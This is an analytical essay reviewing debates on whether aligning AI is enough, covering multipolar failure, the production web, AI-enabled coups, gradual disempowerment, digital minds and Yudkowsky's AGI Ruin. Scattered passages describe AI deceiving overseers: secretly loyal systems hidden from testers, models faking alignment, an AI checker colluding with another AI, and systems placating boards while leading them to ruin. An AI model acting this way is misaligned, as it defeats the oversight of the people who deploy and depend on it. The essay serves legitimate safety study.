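| Multi/multi | Several | Several | Rival airlines each have a system that sets fares |

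In each case, people need to understand what the AI is doing, tell it what they want and stop it if it malfunctions. All three get harder as more people or AI systems are involved. An investor can switch off a trading program, but if five countries share a system and only one thinks it has malfunctioned, they need a rule for deciding who is right.

Critch and Krueger gave two main reasons why it would not be enough to solve the single/single case, in which one person hands a task to one machine. First, once someone works out how to do this safely, others will copy the method, and many such machines will soon be affecting one another. Second, if a system is powerful enough to endanger everyone, many other people and governments will want a say in how its owner uses it.

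AIs that serve their owners perfectly can still produce a result that none of the owners wants. Suppose ten companies fish the same lake, and each has such an AI. An extra boat earns its owner 1 unit but does 2 units of damage to the fish stock, shared equally among the ten companies. The owner loses only 0.2, so each AI correctly advises buying the boat. If all ten companies buy one, each gains 1 and loses 2. An agreement to limit the number of boats would help, but making the AIs more faithful to their owners would not.

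Critch and Krueger started from the concept of "prepotent" AI rather than superintelligence. They called an AI system prepotent if it would change the Earth at least as much as humans have, and humans could not stop the change even if they all agreed to. Such a system need not be smarter than humans, just as a virus can kill an animal by multiplying faster than its immune system can respond. They counted any collection of automated decision-makers as an AI system, so a network of companies could be prepotent even if none of its machines was.

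Critch and Krueger called a prepotent system misaligned if humans could not survive it. They thought most such systems would be misaligned unless people took great care, because humans need a narrow range of temperatures, clean water and breathable air, while machines can work under the sea or in space. Their definition of misalignment covers more than a system failing to do what its owner wants. If the ten fishing programs were powerful enough to starve humanity, Critch and Krueger would call the collection misaligned, even though each program did what its owner wanted.

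"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" was written mainly to suggest research and did not claim that a catastrophe was likely. Of its 29 research directions, 12 were about one human and one machine. The others included ways for a committee to share control of a system and for many systems to cooperate without harming humans.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, saw the issue as a question of relative speed. If AI becomes powerful before anyone can align one system with one user, the future may contain nothing of value. If people solve that problem in time but can't align AI systems as a whole with society, a small minority may get absolute power, or factions may go to war. She thought the second danger should take priority only if researchers were likely to solve the one-user problem anyway, or if solving it would not make the wider problem easy, and she wasn't convinced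 of either.

### The production web

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) described how humanity might die out without any single person or machine being to blame. In the main story, rival technology companies sell software that helps managers make more profitable decisions. The software proves able to manage staff directly, and companies that don't adopt it fall behind.

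Heavily automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another. Together with factories whose robots can build almost anything, they form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their remaining workers retire on generous terms. Goods become very cheap, so nearly everyone is pleased. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing, and courts that judge companies by how they benefit consumers find no harm.

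Eventually even the companies' boards can't tell whether the machines are serving people or merely placating them. By the time everyone is sure that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't shut them down. The companies then use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

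Critch told the story in several versions. In one, software replaces engineers before it replaces managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, and governments demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules grow faster and the others relax theirs to compete. In a fast version, software organisations trading in a digital currency cover the Earth with factories little more than a year after their launch. They win people over by building as many as 100,000 free houses a day.

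The ending is the same each time because companies that produce more quickly and cheaply displace the rest, whoever runs them. Critch called this a robust agent-agnostic process. He compared it to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up, and it doesn't matter much who walks in front. If a government closed one company in the production web, another would take its place. Critch thought people should both align the individual systems and reduce the pressure to compete.

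One reviewer assigned the post to everyone he mentored, but he doubted that large companies would always adopt the most efficient method, since they can stay inefficient for years and customers can object to automation. These frictions would slow the events the post describes and might give people time to notice where they were leading.

### Would aligned machines prevent it?

Kosoy and Christiano objected that the machines in the story were misaligned in the ordinary sense. Christiano asked why an automated chief executive that really served its shareholders would keep producing until they died. It could explain the danger to the board and ask for help in reaching an agreement with other companies. If food and oxygen ran short, it would work as hard to secure them as it did to secure electricity for its factories.

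Christiano also thought that looking after people would cost an aligned company very little. Suppose most companies reinvest 99% of their income, while one reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human welfare. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, that company's share of it would have fallen by about half. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the share of income reinvested, the fall is about 31%. Either way, the company would have become thousands of times richer, and its people would be in no danger of starving.

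Carl Shulman applied the argument to governments. He argued that the leaders of the United States and China would have superintelligent advisers. If those advisers were aligned well enough not to lie about an approaching extinction, they would warn the leaders that uncontrolled competition was going to kill everyone, including them. A handful of powers could force their companies to slow down and could bargain with each other, and they had already avoided nuclear war for decades. Shulman concluded that good one-to-one alignment would prevent Critch's scenarios and remove most of the risk. But he accepted that the great powers might still knowingly take enormous risks, and that his argument would weaken if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers.

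Kosoy added that people might not need to study cooperation between machines in advance, because once they had machines that served them faithfully, they could ask those machines to work out how to cooperate.

Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees. In his version of the story, the automated executive begins by checking its decisions with the board. The check-ins slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to act without them. The executive warns that it will then serve the board less well, but the board tells it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to reach an agreement, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors. He also pointed out that small errors add up. If each decision has a 99.99% chance of being safe, the chance that a million independent decisions are all safe is practically zero.

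Critch also didn't think the machines' skill at bargaining would necessarily save people. Companies might agree more easily on simple goals, such as more production, than on complicated ones, such as protecting what humans care about. A country that wanted to keep up with a rival might copy the rival's most ruthless companies, until such companies dominated both countries. Christiano asked why the ruthless companies would be ahead to begin with, and why companies in different countries would cooperate instead of competing. Critch didn't settle these questions in the discussion.

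Critch and Christiano also disagreed about what counts as misalignment. Christiano thought a machine that keeps its board happy day to day while leading it towards death was a central example of misalignment. He is right, in the narrow sense of the term, if the machine foresees the disaster and keeps quiet. If it explains the danger clearly and the board still tells it to continue, the machine is aligned and the failure is political. Critch's story works without misalignment only if many boards and governments ignore clear warnings about their own deaths, or if their advisers fail to see the danger.

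Another commenter described a scenario in which two countries hand military decisions to AI systems that are loyal but less competent than the countries' leaders believe. The systems sincerely recommend a policy of immediate retaliation, a crisis triggers retaliation, and the war moves too fast for anyone to intervene. In Christiano's breakdown of the problem, this would be a failure of competence. Shulman doubted that leaders would give irreversible control of nuclear weapons to systems so bad at forecasting the policy's result.

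I think Christiano and Shulman were more convincing about the production web itself, because extinction would be slow enough for loyal advisers to raise the alarm. Critch's general point is stronger where events move quickly or where each side would gamble on winning. Good advice doesn't prevent a war if both governments understand the danger and each still prefers the risk to giving in. A later forum post, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, suggests that humanity could survive in a world where a handful of governments each control a superintelligence, but not indefinitely unless the machines find new ways to coordinate.

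Critch estimated at least a 10% chance of extinction this century from two or more cultures racing to give up control of their technology, and at most about a 3% chance of a takeover by a single AI. He also thought companies would fund alignment research anyway, because they want products that do what they ask, so a new researcher could do more good by studying cooperation. Christiano replied that few people were working on alignment yet and that a field takes years to build. He also expected customers to accept systems that only appeared to behave well, so commercial pressure would not make the systems safe enough. Given these disagreements, the two could have advised a student differently even if they had agreed on every probability.

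Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett found similar disagreement among AI safety and governance researchers in a survey they published in June 2021. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate how likely various scenarios were to have caused it, including a takeover by a single superintelligence, the two stories in Christiano's "What failure looks like", war, and misuse. The respondents disagreed considerably about which was most likely, and most were very unsure of their own estimates. Because the question assumed a catastrophe, the answers don't show how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. The superintelligence scenario and both of Christiano's stories involve misaligned machines, so respondents could disagree about which of these was most likely and still agree that alignment was the main problem, unless they gave a large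 share of the probability to war or misuse.

### What success would require

By 2022 some writers had turned from ways to fail to descriptions of success. One model, which circulated on the Effective Altruism Forum and grew loosely out of a conversation with Nate Soares of MIRI, had three "pillars":

- technical research that makes it possible to build an aligned AGI and to recognise one
- developers who understand the risk and refuse to release an unsafe system
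- enough coordination between developers that none of them feels forced to release one early

In this model humanity needs 100 points. It might get about 33 from each pillar, or 90 from one and 5 from each of the others. Great success in one area can therefore make up for weakness elsewhere, whereas on Dai's list no success can make up for a single disaster. But each pillar needs at least a few points, since even a cheap and perfect technical solution is useless if developers don't adopt it.

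The pillars also affect one another. If researchers could reliably read an AI's thoughts, developers would find it much easier to make good decisions about releasing it. A government competent enough to get one pillar right is also more likely to get the others right. So if each of the three pillars has a 10% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is higher than one in a thousand.

Several examples show how partial success could still end in failure. In one, DeepMind has a large safety team and is nearly ready to release an aligned AGI when it receives false information that Microsoft is about to release its own. DeepMind's leader decides that DeepMind's system is probably safer than Microsoft's and releases it before the safety team has finished, and the system kills everyone. In another, the leading companies form a careful coalition, but the US government breaks it up under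 antitrust law and one of the companies then rushes ahead.

The three pillars are a multi-condition view of remedies, but they all exist to prevent one danger: the release of an unaligned AGI, which the model assumes would kill everyone. In the formula, all three raise the chance of alignment, while the second factor hardly appears. In one of the model's happy endings, MIRI finds a complete solution, every laboratory applies it, and the Chinese company Baidu releases an aligned AGI. The story doesn't cover what Baidu or the Chinese government then does with it. The post left open whether releasing an aligned AGI should count as total success, and one reader suggested adding conditions, such as avoiding war and misuse and then using the AGI well.

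Also in 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, Max Räuker and three co-authors sketched six ways in which the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, might go well. In four of them, politics does much of the work:

- Companies and regulators combine many imperfect safeguards, so that when one misses a dangerous system another catches it.
- An AI trading system causes a stock market crash and a deep recession, and governments respond with strict rules.
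- The United States and China agree to restrict development until joint research projects have built a safe system.
- One government project gets so far ahead that it can afford to be careful, and it offers other countries access to its technology if they stop their own projects.

In the other two scenarios, alignment turns out to be easy or the developers are lucky. In the easy case, more capable models understand human values better and don't try to gain influence, and researchers can look inside them to correct the occasional fault. Hobbhahn and his co-authors compared this to parents usually caring for their children and democratic governments often serving their voters, both for fairly simple reasons. They thought the comparison was weak and the scenario unlikely.

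In the lucky case, alignment research makes no breakthrough, but the first transformative system happens to do roughly what its operators intend. Safety researchers persuade the operators to use it to develop reliable methods for aligning later systems, and governments and companies help get everyone to adopt them. A single aligned system is not enough in this case, because someone else could build a dangerous one the following year.

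The easy scenario ends once the machines are aligned. A reader objected that this left out whose goals they would serve. Bad people might build the first aligned systems, or well-meaning people might build them and have no idea what to do next. The reader thought a full success story should deal with both possibilities. The reply was that the criticism was fair and that covering every problem would have made the post much longer.

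Another reader asked how stable any of these successes would be. Someone replied that the most realistic outcome might resemble the present situation with nuclear weapons "but on steroids". Several powers would control the technology and most of them would follow the rules, but there would be a continuing risk that a small disturbance could make the whole arrangement collapse.

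## Lists of what a good outcome requires, 2023–2026

Most of the lists and success stories of 2019–2022 appeared on specialist forums. From 2023, lists also came from people with more direct influence over AI, including a major funder of AI safety work, researchers at Google DeepMind and the chief executive of Anthropic. They all treated misaligned AI as a serious danger and named others that alignment would not remove.

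### Six lists compared

In *Transformative AI issues (not just misalignment)* (2023), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, looked for early choices about AI that could change the future dramatically and permanently. One example is whether people first use powerful AI to find out what is true or to manipulate each other. He rejected the view that AI will mainly speed up science and technology, so that people get the same future sooner and have nothing special to prepare for.

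*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) sorted the dangers by four causes. Someone may use AI to do harm on purpose. Competition may push companies and armies to deploy unsafe systems, although this is in nobody's interest. A developer may have an accident, as the operators of Chernobyl did, or let someone steal its system. And a system more intelligent than its makers may escape their control, a problem Hendrycks and colleagues considered more technical than the other three.

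In January 2024 the researcher Lukas Finnveden published a collection of project ideas that deliberately left out alignment. A year later, problems outside alignment had become Forethought's main agenda. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expected AI to compress a century of technological progress into about a decade. They asked readers to imagine a century of intellectual progress happening between 1925 and 1935, with governments having to respond to all of it in that time. They called the decisions that people would be forced to make in such a period "grand challenges".

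*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025), by Rohin Shah and his colleagues at Google DeepMind, names four kinds of risk but concentrates on misuse and misalignment, where they thought technical work would be most useful. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, covered a wider range of risks in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), including mass unemployment and the seizure of power by governments or AI companies.

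The last column of the table follows the authors where they discuss what alignment would leave unsolved, and otherwise applies the narrow definition of alignment.

| Author | Date | Risks or issues named | What remains if alignment is solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Karnofsky | 2023 | Misaligned AI; power imbalances; early uses of AI; new life forms; lasting policies and norms; speed of development | Everything except misaligned AI |
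| Hendrycks and colleagues | 2023 | Malicious use; AI races; organisational accidents; rogue AIs | Malicious use, automated warfare, theft of systems, mass unemployment |
| Finnveden | January 2024 | Governance during very fast growth; the effect of AI on public reasoning; digital minds; cooperation between AI systems; backup plans in case alignment fails | Everything except the backup plans |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | March 2025 | AI takeover; destructive technologies; concentrated power; value lock-in; AI agents and digital minds; space governance; competitive pressures; damage to public reasoning; missed abundance; unknown problems | Everything except AI takeover, though aligned AI could handle some of it later |
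| Shah and colleagues (Google DeepMind) | April 2025 | Misuse; misalignment; mistakes; structural risks | Misuse, honest mistakes, structural risks |
| Amodei | January 2026 | AI systems acting on their own goals; misuse for destruction; misuse for seizing power; economic disruption; indirect effects of rapid change | Everything except the first |

### Risks and necessary conditions

A list of necessary conditions makes a stronger claim than a list of risks, because failing to meet any one condition is enough to prevent a good outcome. Avoiding a harm is a necessary condition only if that harm would permanently ruin the future. Mass unemployment, for example, is on several of these lists, but a country could go through ten years of it and recover.

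None of the six lists presents every entry as a necessary condition. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that some of the catastrophes they listed were more likely than others and that some could not happen together. Their categories are also causes rather than outcomes, and several can contribute to a single disaster.

MacAskill and Moorhouse gave the most precise criterion for their list. They counted a development as a grand challenge if decisions about it change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1% of the difference between immediate, painless extinction and a civilisation in which everyone works together for the best outcome. This threshold is low. Ten challenges that only just passed it would together account for about 1% of the value at stake, so someone could accept all ten and still think alignment was 99% of the problem. They clearly thought several of their challenges were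 far above the threshold, but they didn't estimate how far.

Karnofsky was fairly hopeful about the second factor in the formula, the chance that everything else goes right once AI is aligned. He guessed that if people handled the other issues on his list neither amazingly nor catastrophically, life was more likely to get better than worse in the long run, though he was far from confident. Misaligned AI was the only issue he said would make all the others irrelevant. He kept it as his own priority, partly because he thought misalignment was likely unless people took steps to prevent it, and partly because he found it hard to say anything about the other issues that would hold up in a radically different future. He was confident that it would be bad for AI to defeat humanity and good for good decision-makers to make the key decisions, but much less confident that anyone could identify those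 decision-makers. He had seen two rival companies each say that it must build powerful AI before the other to protect the world.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, including ARCHES co-author David Krueger, more clearly presents a condition as necessary. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system suddenly trying to seize power, and that this loss would itself be an existential catastrophe. On this view, a good outcome requires people to keep that influence, and making each AI system do what its user wants is not enough to ensure that they do.

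Conditions can also conflict. MacAskill and Moorhouse noted that merging all advanced AI projects into one would ease the race between them but concentrate power, and argued that working on one danger as if it were the only one may make things worse. Amodei described a similar conflict between taking time to make AI safe and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states.

### How a few people could seize power

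*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. It considers AI systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy and breaking into computers. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects would be best placed to use such systems for a coup.

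Dictators today still need other people. Soldiers have to obey, officials have to carry out orders and workers have to keep the economy running, so each of these groups can bring down a ruler by refusing. AI could remove this protection in a few steps:

1. Governments and armies replace people with AI systems, because the systems are cheaper and better and because rival countries are doing the same.
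2. A leader arranges for the systems to put his orders first, whatever the law says.
3. He uses them to arrest opponents or surround the parliament.
4. Strikes and civil disobedience fail, because AI systems do the work of anyone who walks out.

The head of an AI company might gain control of an army through what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties. Once AI systems do most of the company's research, its chief executive could tell them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would build the same loyalty into the one after it, and no human employee would need to know. The army would eventually buy the systems and test them, but the company might be so far ahead that no outside tester could find the hidden loyalty. Researchers have already built small demonstration models that hide a goal until they can act on it.

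A leader might also keep the best AI to himself. With millions of copies of a superhuman system, he could design new weapons without human engineers who might warn the public, or take control of existing military robots. He wouldn't need to match the whole army, since plotters have carried out past coups with a few battalions when they could keep the rest of the armed forces from intervening.

All of this requires AI that does what someone tells it, so progress on alignment makes it easier. Secret loyalty also exposes a gap in the narrow definition, which assumes that a system's makers and users want the same thing. A military robot that secretly obeys the head of the company that built it is aligned with its maker but not with the army that bought it. Much the same checks would find a hidden loyalty or a system with goals of its own. Davidson and colleagues recommended audits, monitoring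 of AI systems, and better security against tampering partly because these measures help against both dangers.

Someone could also gain lasting power without a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse gave an example in which two economies follow the same growth curve, but one is slightly further along it. If both grow at a constant rate, in proportion to e^t, and one is one unit of time ahead, it is always about 2.7 times as large as the other. If growth instead keeps accelerating, so that the economies follow e^(t²), the ratio between them is e^((t+1)² − t²), or e^(2t+1). The leading economy is then about 20 times as large at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. The leader could end up with nearly everything without breaking any law or harming anyone, and every AI system involved could be perfectly obedient.

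Davidson called the risk of coups comparable in importance to AI takeover and much more neglected. He thought work on it would be worthwhile even if a human takeover were only a tenth as bad as an AI takeover. A reader objected that on this assumption a coup might improve the expected outcome. If there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover that destroys all the value of the future, the expected value is 0.7. If a human dictator destroys only a tenth of the value, and his coup ends the race and so prevents any AI takeover, the expected value rises to 0.9.

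A reply in the same discussion argued that a successful coup is evidence that alignment was working, because AI systems able to take over a country handed power to the person who had asked for it. Coups would then happen mostly in worlds where no AI takeover was coming. If they happen in half of those worlds and none of the others, the expected value falls from 0.7 to 0.665. The objector was not persuaded, because misaligned systems might keep a human leader in place for a while if he was useful to them. Both sides also assumed that a coup would reduce the value of the outcome by a tenth, but Davidson had argued that one person taking over the world might be even worse than AI doing so.

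The proposed protections may be hard to keep, because a leader planning a coup might remove them first. One reader raised the possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders would respond to the danger by putting their own allies in charge of AI companies. Davidson and colleagues hoped to get agreement early, while even powerful people can't be sure they would be the ones to benefit.

### How people could lose influence without a coup

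Kulveit and colleagues described a slower process that needs no plot. Institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because institutions need them. A government that depends on taxes from its citizens' wages has reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content. A company needs workers, and a film studio needs writers and an audience. The danger is that AI gradually removes this need:

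1. AI systems become better and cheaper than people at one job after another, including management, policy advice and creative work.
2. Each company or ministry hands over the work voluntarily, usually for a good reason.
3. Those that refuse fall behind, so they eventually do the same.
4. People can no longer put pressure on institutions by withdrawing their work, and institutions lose a reason to look after them.
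5. The loss spreads. Companies that no longer need workers use their money to influence laws, and governments that no longer need taxpayers have less reason to resist.
6. By the time people want to reverse the process, they no longer have the means to do so.

Suppose a government gets 70% of its revenue from taxes on people's wages and spending. A general strike will force it to negotiate within weeks. If automated companies later pay 98% of all taxes, the same strike hardly affects the budget. Citizens may still have the vote, but the government no longer risks much revenue by ignoring an election.

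This scenario doesn't require any AI to disobey instructions. A ministry's AI does what the ministry asks, and a company's AI makes money for the company. The mechanism resembles Critch's production web, but the outcome would be bad even without extinction, because people could no longer steer their own societies.

One objection is that people who don't work can still own things. Karnofsky noted that many of the biggest companies mostly belong to large numbers of individuals through mutual funds. Machines could compete ruthlessly under a system of property rights while ordinary investors spent the profits as they liked. In a very rich world, even a little spare income might pay for many good lives. This is a serious objection, but it helps only people who own something, and MacAskill and Moorhouse observed that wealth is already much more unequal than income. It also depends on courts and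 police continuing to protect the property of people they no longer need.

Christiano and Shulman's earlier argument that loyal AI advisers would warn people before it was too late applies here too. The process is slow, so there should be time for many warnings, and AI might help people negotiate an agreement to keep humans in important roles. But a warning gives no single company a reason to do so before its competitors. Whether loyal advice would be enough therefore depends on whether governments can still impose a common rule when they receive it.

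### How people could mistreat digital minds

Coups and gradual disempowerment mainly harm humans. A third argument concerns harm to AI systems themselves, or to digital people, which are computer simulations of particular humans. If some of these have experiences that matter morally, a future in which humans are safe and rich could still be terrible for most of the minds in it. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom did much of the early work on this in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) and later papers.

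Nobody knows what makes something conscious, so developers may create vast numbers of minds without knowing whether any of them can suffer. MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that commercial pressure would make this harder to find out. Customers want companions and assistants that seem human, so some companies will build systems that act as if they have feelings, whether or not they do. Others will find it convenient to train their systems to deny being conscious, or to say that they enjoy serving people. In both cases, training shapes the system's behaviour, so that behaviour is very little evidence of what the system experiences, if anything.

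Owners then design their systems for profit, which MacAskill and Moorhouse compared with poultry farming. Breeders have produced chickens that grow about four times as fast as those of the 1950s, and hens that lay up to 300 eggs a year, compared with 10 to 15 for their wild ancestors. Farmers slaughter more than 70 billion chickens a year for meat. Digital minds are far easier to copy than chickens, so a harmful design could spread to billions of instances before anyone had settled whether it was harmful. By then, large industries would depend on it and oppose changes to the law.

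People could also make the opposite mistake and give digital minds too much. In a country with 150 million human voters, a company that ran 200 million copies of one program would win every election if each copy had a vote. Karnofsky raised the related case of someone who creates billions of minds designed to believe in a particular ideology. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that some digital minds might get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, so maximising total well-being could leave humans with nothing. They thought a compromise could satisfy nearly everyone, because in a very rich world humans could live very well on a tiny share.

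Alignment doesn't settle how AI systems should be treated, and may complicate the question. If a system is a moral patient (a being whose interests matter for their own sake), some ways of controlling it may be wrong. Giving AI systems rights could reduce their incentive to deceive people, by letting them pursue what they want openly, but it could also give misaligned systems more power to start from. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggested some minimum standards, such as letting a conscious system refuse a task for good reasons and say that it wants to leave its situation. They thought the most important work for now was to research which rights would be desirable.

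Whether a good outcome requires treating digital minds well depends on what counts as a good future and on facts that nobody has established. Getting this question wrong would do little harm if no digital system is conscious, but if most future conscious beings are digital, their treatment matters more than almost anything else.

### Could an aligned superintelligence solve the rest?

The main objection to all three arguments is that the problems they raise can wait. MacAskill and Moorhouse stated it as a dilemma. If superintelligence is badly misaligned, it will take over, and the other problems won't matter. If it is aligned, people can ask it to solve them. Either way, alignment is the only problem that needs work now. This is a more modest version of Yudkowsky's old plan, because the machine helps when people ask and doesn't have to rule the world.

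They agreed with part of this objection. If AI will soon be able to discover drugs much faster than people can, searching for drug candidates by hand today is mainly useful for the years before that AI arrives. They thought the same mostly applied to nanotechnology and to methods of reshaping human preferences, which will probably come late. But they argued that waiting would be a mistake in other cases.

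Some problems arise before AI is capable enough to help solve them. A coup, for example, doesn't need superintelligence, only AI good enough to replace soldiers or hack their weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected this danger to come earlier than AI takeover, because AI systems can surely take over more easily with help from powerful humans. If a coup succeeds, the people who carried it out will control later, more capable systems, and nobody else will be able to use those systems to restore democracy.

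The chance to deal with other problems comes well before the problems themselves. The rules countries are already setting for autonomous weapons could affect the size of the drone armies they build later. A major new agreement on outer space might come by about 2027, and the last important one has stood nearly unchanged for almost 60 years. Negotiating a treaty or replacing a president also takes months or years, and a superintelligent adviser can't necessarily speed this up. Voters and company boards are choosing some of the people who will control the first superintelligence, years before it exists.

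One kind of agreement is possible only while nobody knows who will win. Suppose the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence, and one of them thinks it has a 20% chance of winning and controlling everything. Suppose also that extra resources matter less the more a country has, so that the value of a share is its square root. A 20% chance of everything is then worth 0.2, while a guaranteed fifth is worth about 0.45, so the country should prefer the guarantee. Its rival has an 80% chance of winning, worth 0.8, and a guaranteed four-fifths is worth about 0.89, so it should also agree. Once either country has won, however, it can keep everything and would only lose by sharing.

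That example shows why the timing matters, but also why such an agreement is weak. The winner will want to break it just when it is supposed to take effect. The agreement is useful only if something can force the winner to comply, such as AI systems that both sides have checked and that will refuse to help with a violation. MacAskill and Moorhouse accepted that credible commitments would be very hard to make, but suggested that AI might help.

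People may also not ask for good advice or follow it. Governments can already consult impartial experts, but leaders often choose advisers for their loyalty. Developers might train superintelligent advisers to tell politicians what they want to hear, or only a few people might have access to such advisers. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore wanted developers to decide in advance how AI should behave in unusual situations. For example, if an AI is instructed to obey both the US Constitution and the president, someone has to decide what it should do when the president orders it to violate the Constitution. An AI that refuses such orders could prevent a coup, but its designers would then be choosing whom it should obey.

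The reply to the objection is strongest for coups, because a successful coup can determine who controls all later help from AI. It is weaker for gradual disempowerment, since aligned systems would probably be available for much of the process. For digital minds, its strength depends on politics. A superintelligence may well understand consciousness better than any philosopher, but owners who profit from a system have little reason to ask whether it suffers. MacAskill and Moorhouse also showed only that some problems can't safely wait, not that people would probably fail to solve them. The multi-condition framing requires both a reason to start early and a substantial chance of failure.

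### The case for working only on takeover

MacAskill and Moorhouse announced their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2025. Most of the discussion was between Moorhouse and Greg Colbourn, a critic campaigning for a moratorium on superintelligence. Colbourn estimated the risk of takeover at about 90% if anyone built a superintelligence. He thought the paper assumed that people could align or control one, which nobody had shown to be possible even in principle. He argued that the other grand challenges would hardly matter without alignment or control, because they mostly arise in worlds where humans are still in control. He thought the only workable solution was to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which would also remove nearly all the other problems the paper described.

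Moorhouse agreed that anyone who thinks takeover is overwhelmingly likely should concentrate on preventing it. But he denied that people should do so merely because a takeover would ruin everything else. A car crash on the way to a wedding would ruin all the preparations, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. It also matters how likely the disaster is and how much the money would reduce the risk. Colbourn replied that the comparison failed because crashes are unlikely. In his version, one of the couple is about to leave on a mission to Mars that half the engineers among the guests expect to be fatal. In that case, it would make sense to spend the whole budget on stopping the mission.

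Moorhouse also compared two people who put the chance of takeover at 60% and 1%. If the same effort removes the same fraction of the takeover risk in both cases, the first person should value that effort 60 times as highly as the second. Work on other problems matters only if there is no takeover, which the first person thinks is 40% likely and the second 99%, so the first should value that work about 0.4 times as highly. Their disagreement therefore affects the value of preventing takeover much more than the value of other work. If the first person's estimate is instead Colbourn's 90%, the figures become 90 times and about 0.1 times. Colbourn thought even 0.1 was too high, because if the only way to avoid takeover is not to build superintelligence, preparing for life with it is mostly wasted.

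Their disagreement was thus about how likely takeover was, and neither had a way to settle that. Colbourn asked what people who put the risk at 10% expected to happen in the other 90% of futures. Moorhouse answered that the future is hard to describe and that failing to describe it isn't evidence for one particular disaster. He pointed out that people in the 1970s who doubted predictions of global collapse from overpopulation couldn't say exactly which inventions would prevent it. Colbourn replied that those sceptics at least had sound theoretical arguments, and he thought there were none for the claim that people could control a superintelligence.

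Colbourn also claimed that alignment would need "at least 13 9s" of reliability, meaning a failure rate of at most one in ten trillion. If an AI takes a trillion actions and each has that chance of leading to disaster, the total risk is about 10%. Another reader, Sharmake, answered that hardly any of those actions would give the AI a real opportunity to escape. With a thousand real opportunities, a failure rate of one in ten thousand gives the same total risk. Sharmake thought even less reliability might be enough, since developers who caught one attempt could study it and train against it. Colbourn doubted that they would catch one in time.

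Colbourn supported his position with Wei Dai's estimate that the existential risk from AI was about 80%. Moorhouse noted that this wasn't an estimate of takeover risk. Dai had reached it by asking what could keep various imagined futures from becoming lastingly safe, and he had linked to his own list of AI risks as an example of the obstacles. Colbourn thought most of that list was about things AI systems might do, but many of its entries concern people in full control of their AI. Dai's estimate supports the multi-condition framing at least as well as it supports working only on takeover.

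Even Colbourn did not claim that alignment would be enough for a good outcome. He wrote that the other issues would become relevant once people could build superintelligence safely, or once the world had agreed on a solution and decided to accept the remaining risk. Moorhouse thought it more likely than not that humanity would avoid a full takeover, but he called current efforts to prevent one "embarrassingly inadequate" and conceded that the paper should perhaps have said more about a pause. The two disagreed more about the chance of alignment than about what would still have to go right afterwards.

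## The case that alignment still decides the outcome, 2022–2026

Yudkowsky's view is like Colbourn's but more pessimistic. He has defended it since 2022, when he published *AGI Ruin*, a list of some forty reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone.

He set a low bar for success. If an AGI could complete one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing over a billion people, he would accept that, and if anyone survived, he would call alignment solved. Twenty years earlier he had hoped that an aligned superintelligence would protect people from every other danger, which would put the second factor in the formula close to 1. His 2022 argument relied much more on the first factor being close to 0. It resembles the row of the table in which alignment has a 5% chance and hardly anything else is worth working on. Someone can accept this argument and still think that people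 who managed to build obedient machines would face serious dangers.

### Why it would hardly matter who builds it

Like Bostrom, Yudkowsky thought people would get only one chance to align a superintelligence, and he thought most of the danger came from having to succeed on this "first critical try". He expected people to solve alignment if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and he thought a textbook from a century in the future might let them build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

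Experience with weak systems might not help much. Developers can train a system to behave well only in conditions where its bad behaviour does no lasting harm, and they then need the good behaviour to persist when it has much more dangerous options. Yudkowsky expected a system's abilities to carry over to new conditions better than its goals. Training corrects a false belief because the system's predictions fail, but it doesn't correct a slightly wrong goal that produces the right answer in every test. His example was evolution, which selected human ancestors only for passing on their genes. Humans became intelligent enough to land on the Moon, but they never acquired the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible, as their invention of contraception shows.

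Some faults would also appear late, including pretending to be aligned in order to deceive the programmers. Yudkowsky reasoned that if the timing of this fault was typical, about half of the others would appear only after it. Developers would then be looking for those faults in systems that might be hiding them.

Yudkowsky argued that developers couldn't avoid all this by building only weak systems, because a weak system can't stop anyone else from building a strong one. He guessed that two years after the leading project became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. The leader would therefore have to use its AGI for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to prevent every other project from building an unaligned one. His example was burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He said he didn't advocate this and had picked it to show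 roughly how much power such an act would take. He claimed that any act powerful enough to work would also be unsafe.

He didn't expect several superintelligences to keep one another in check either. If there were twenty with different goals, he thought they would cooperate with each other and leave humans out. An AI assigned to check another AI's designs could approve a deadly design in return for half the universe.

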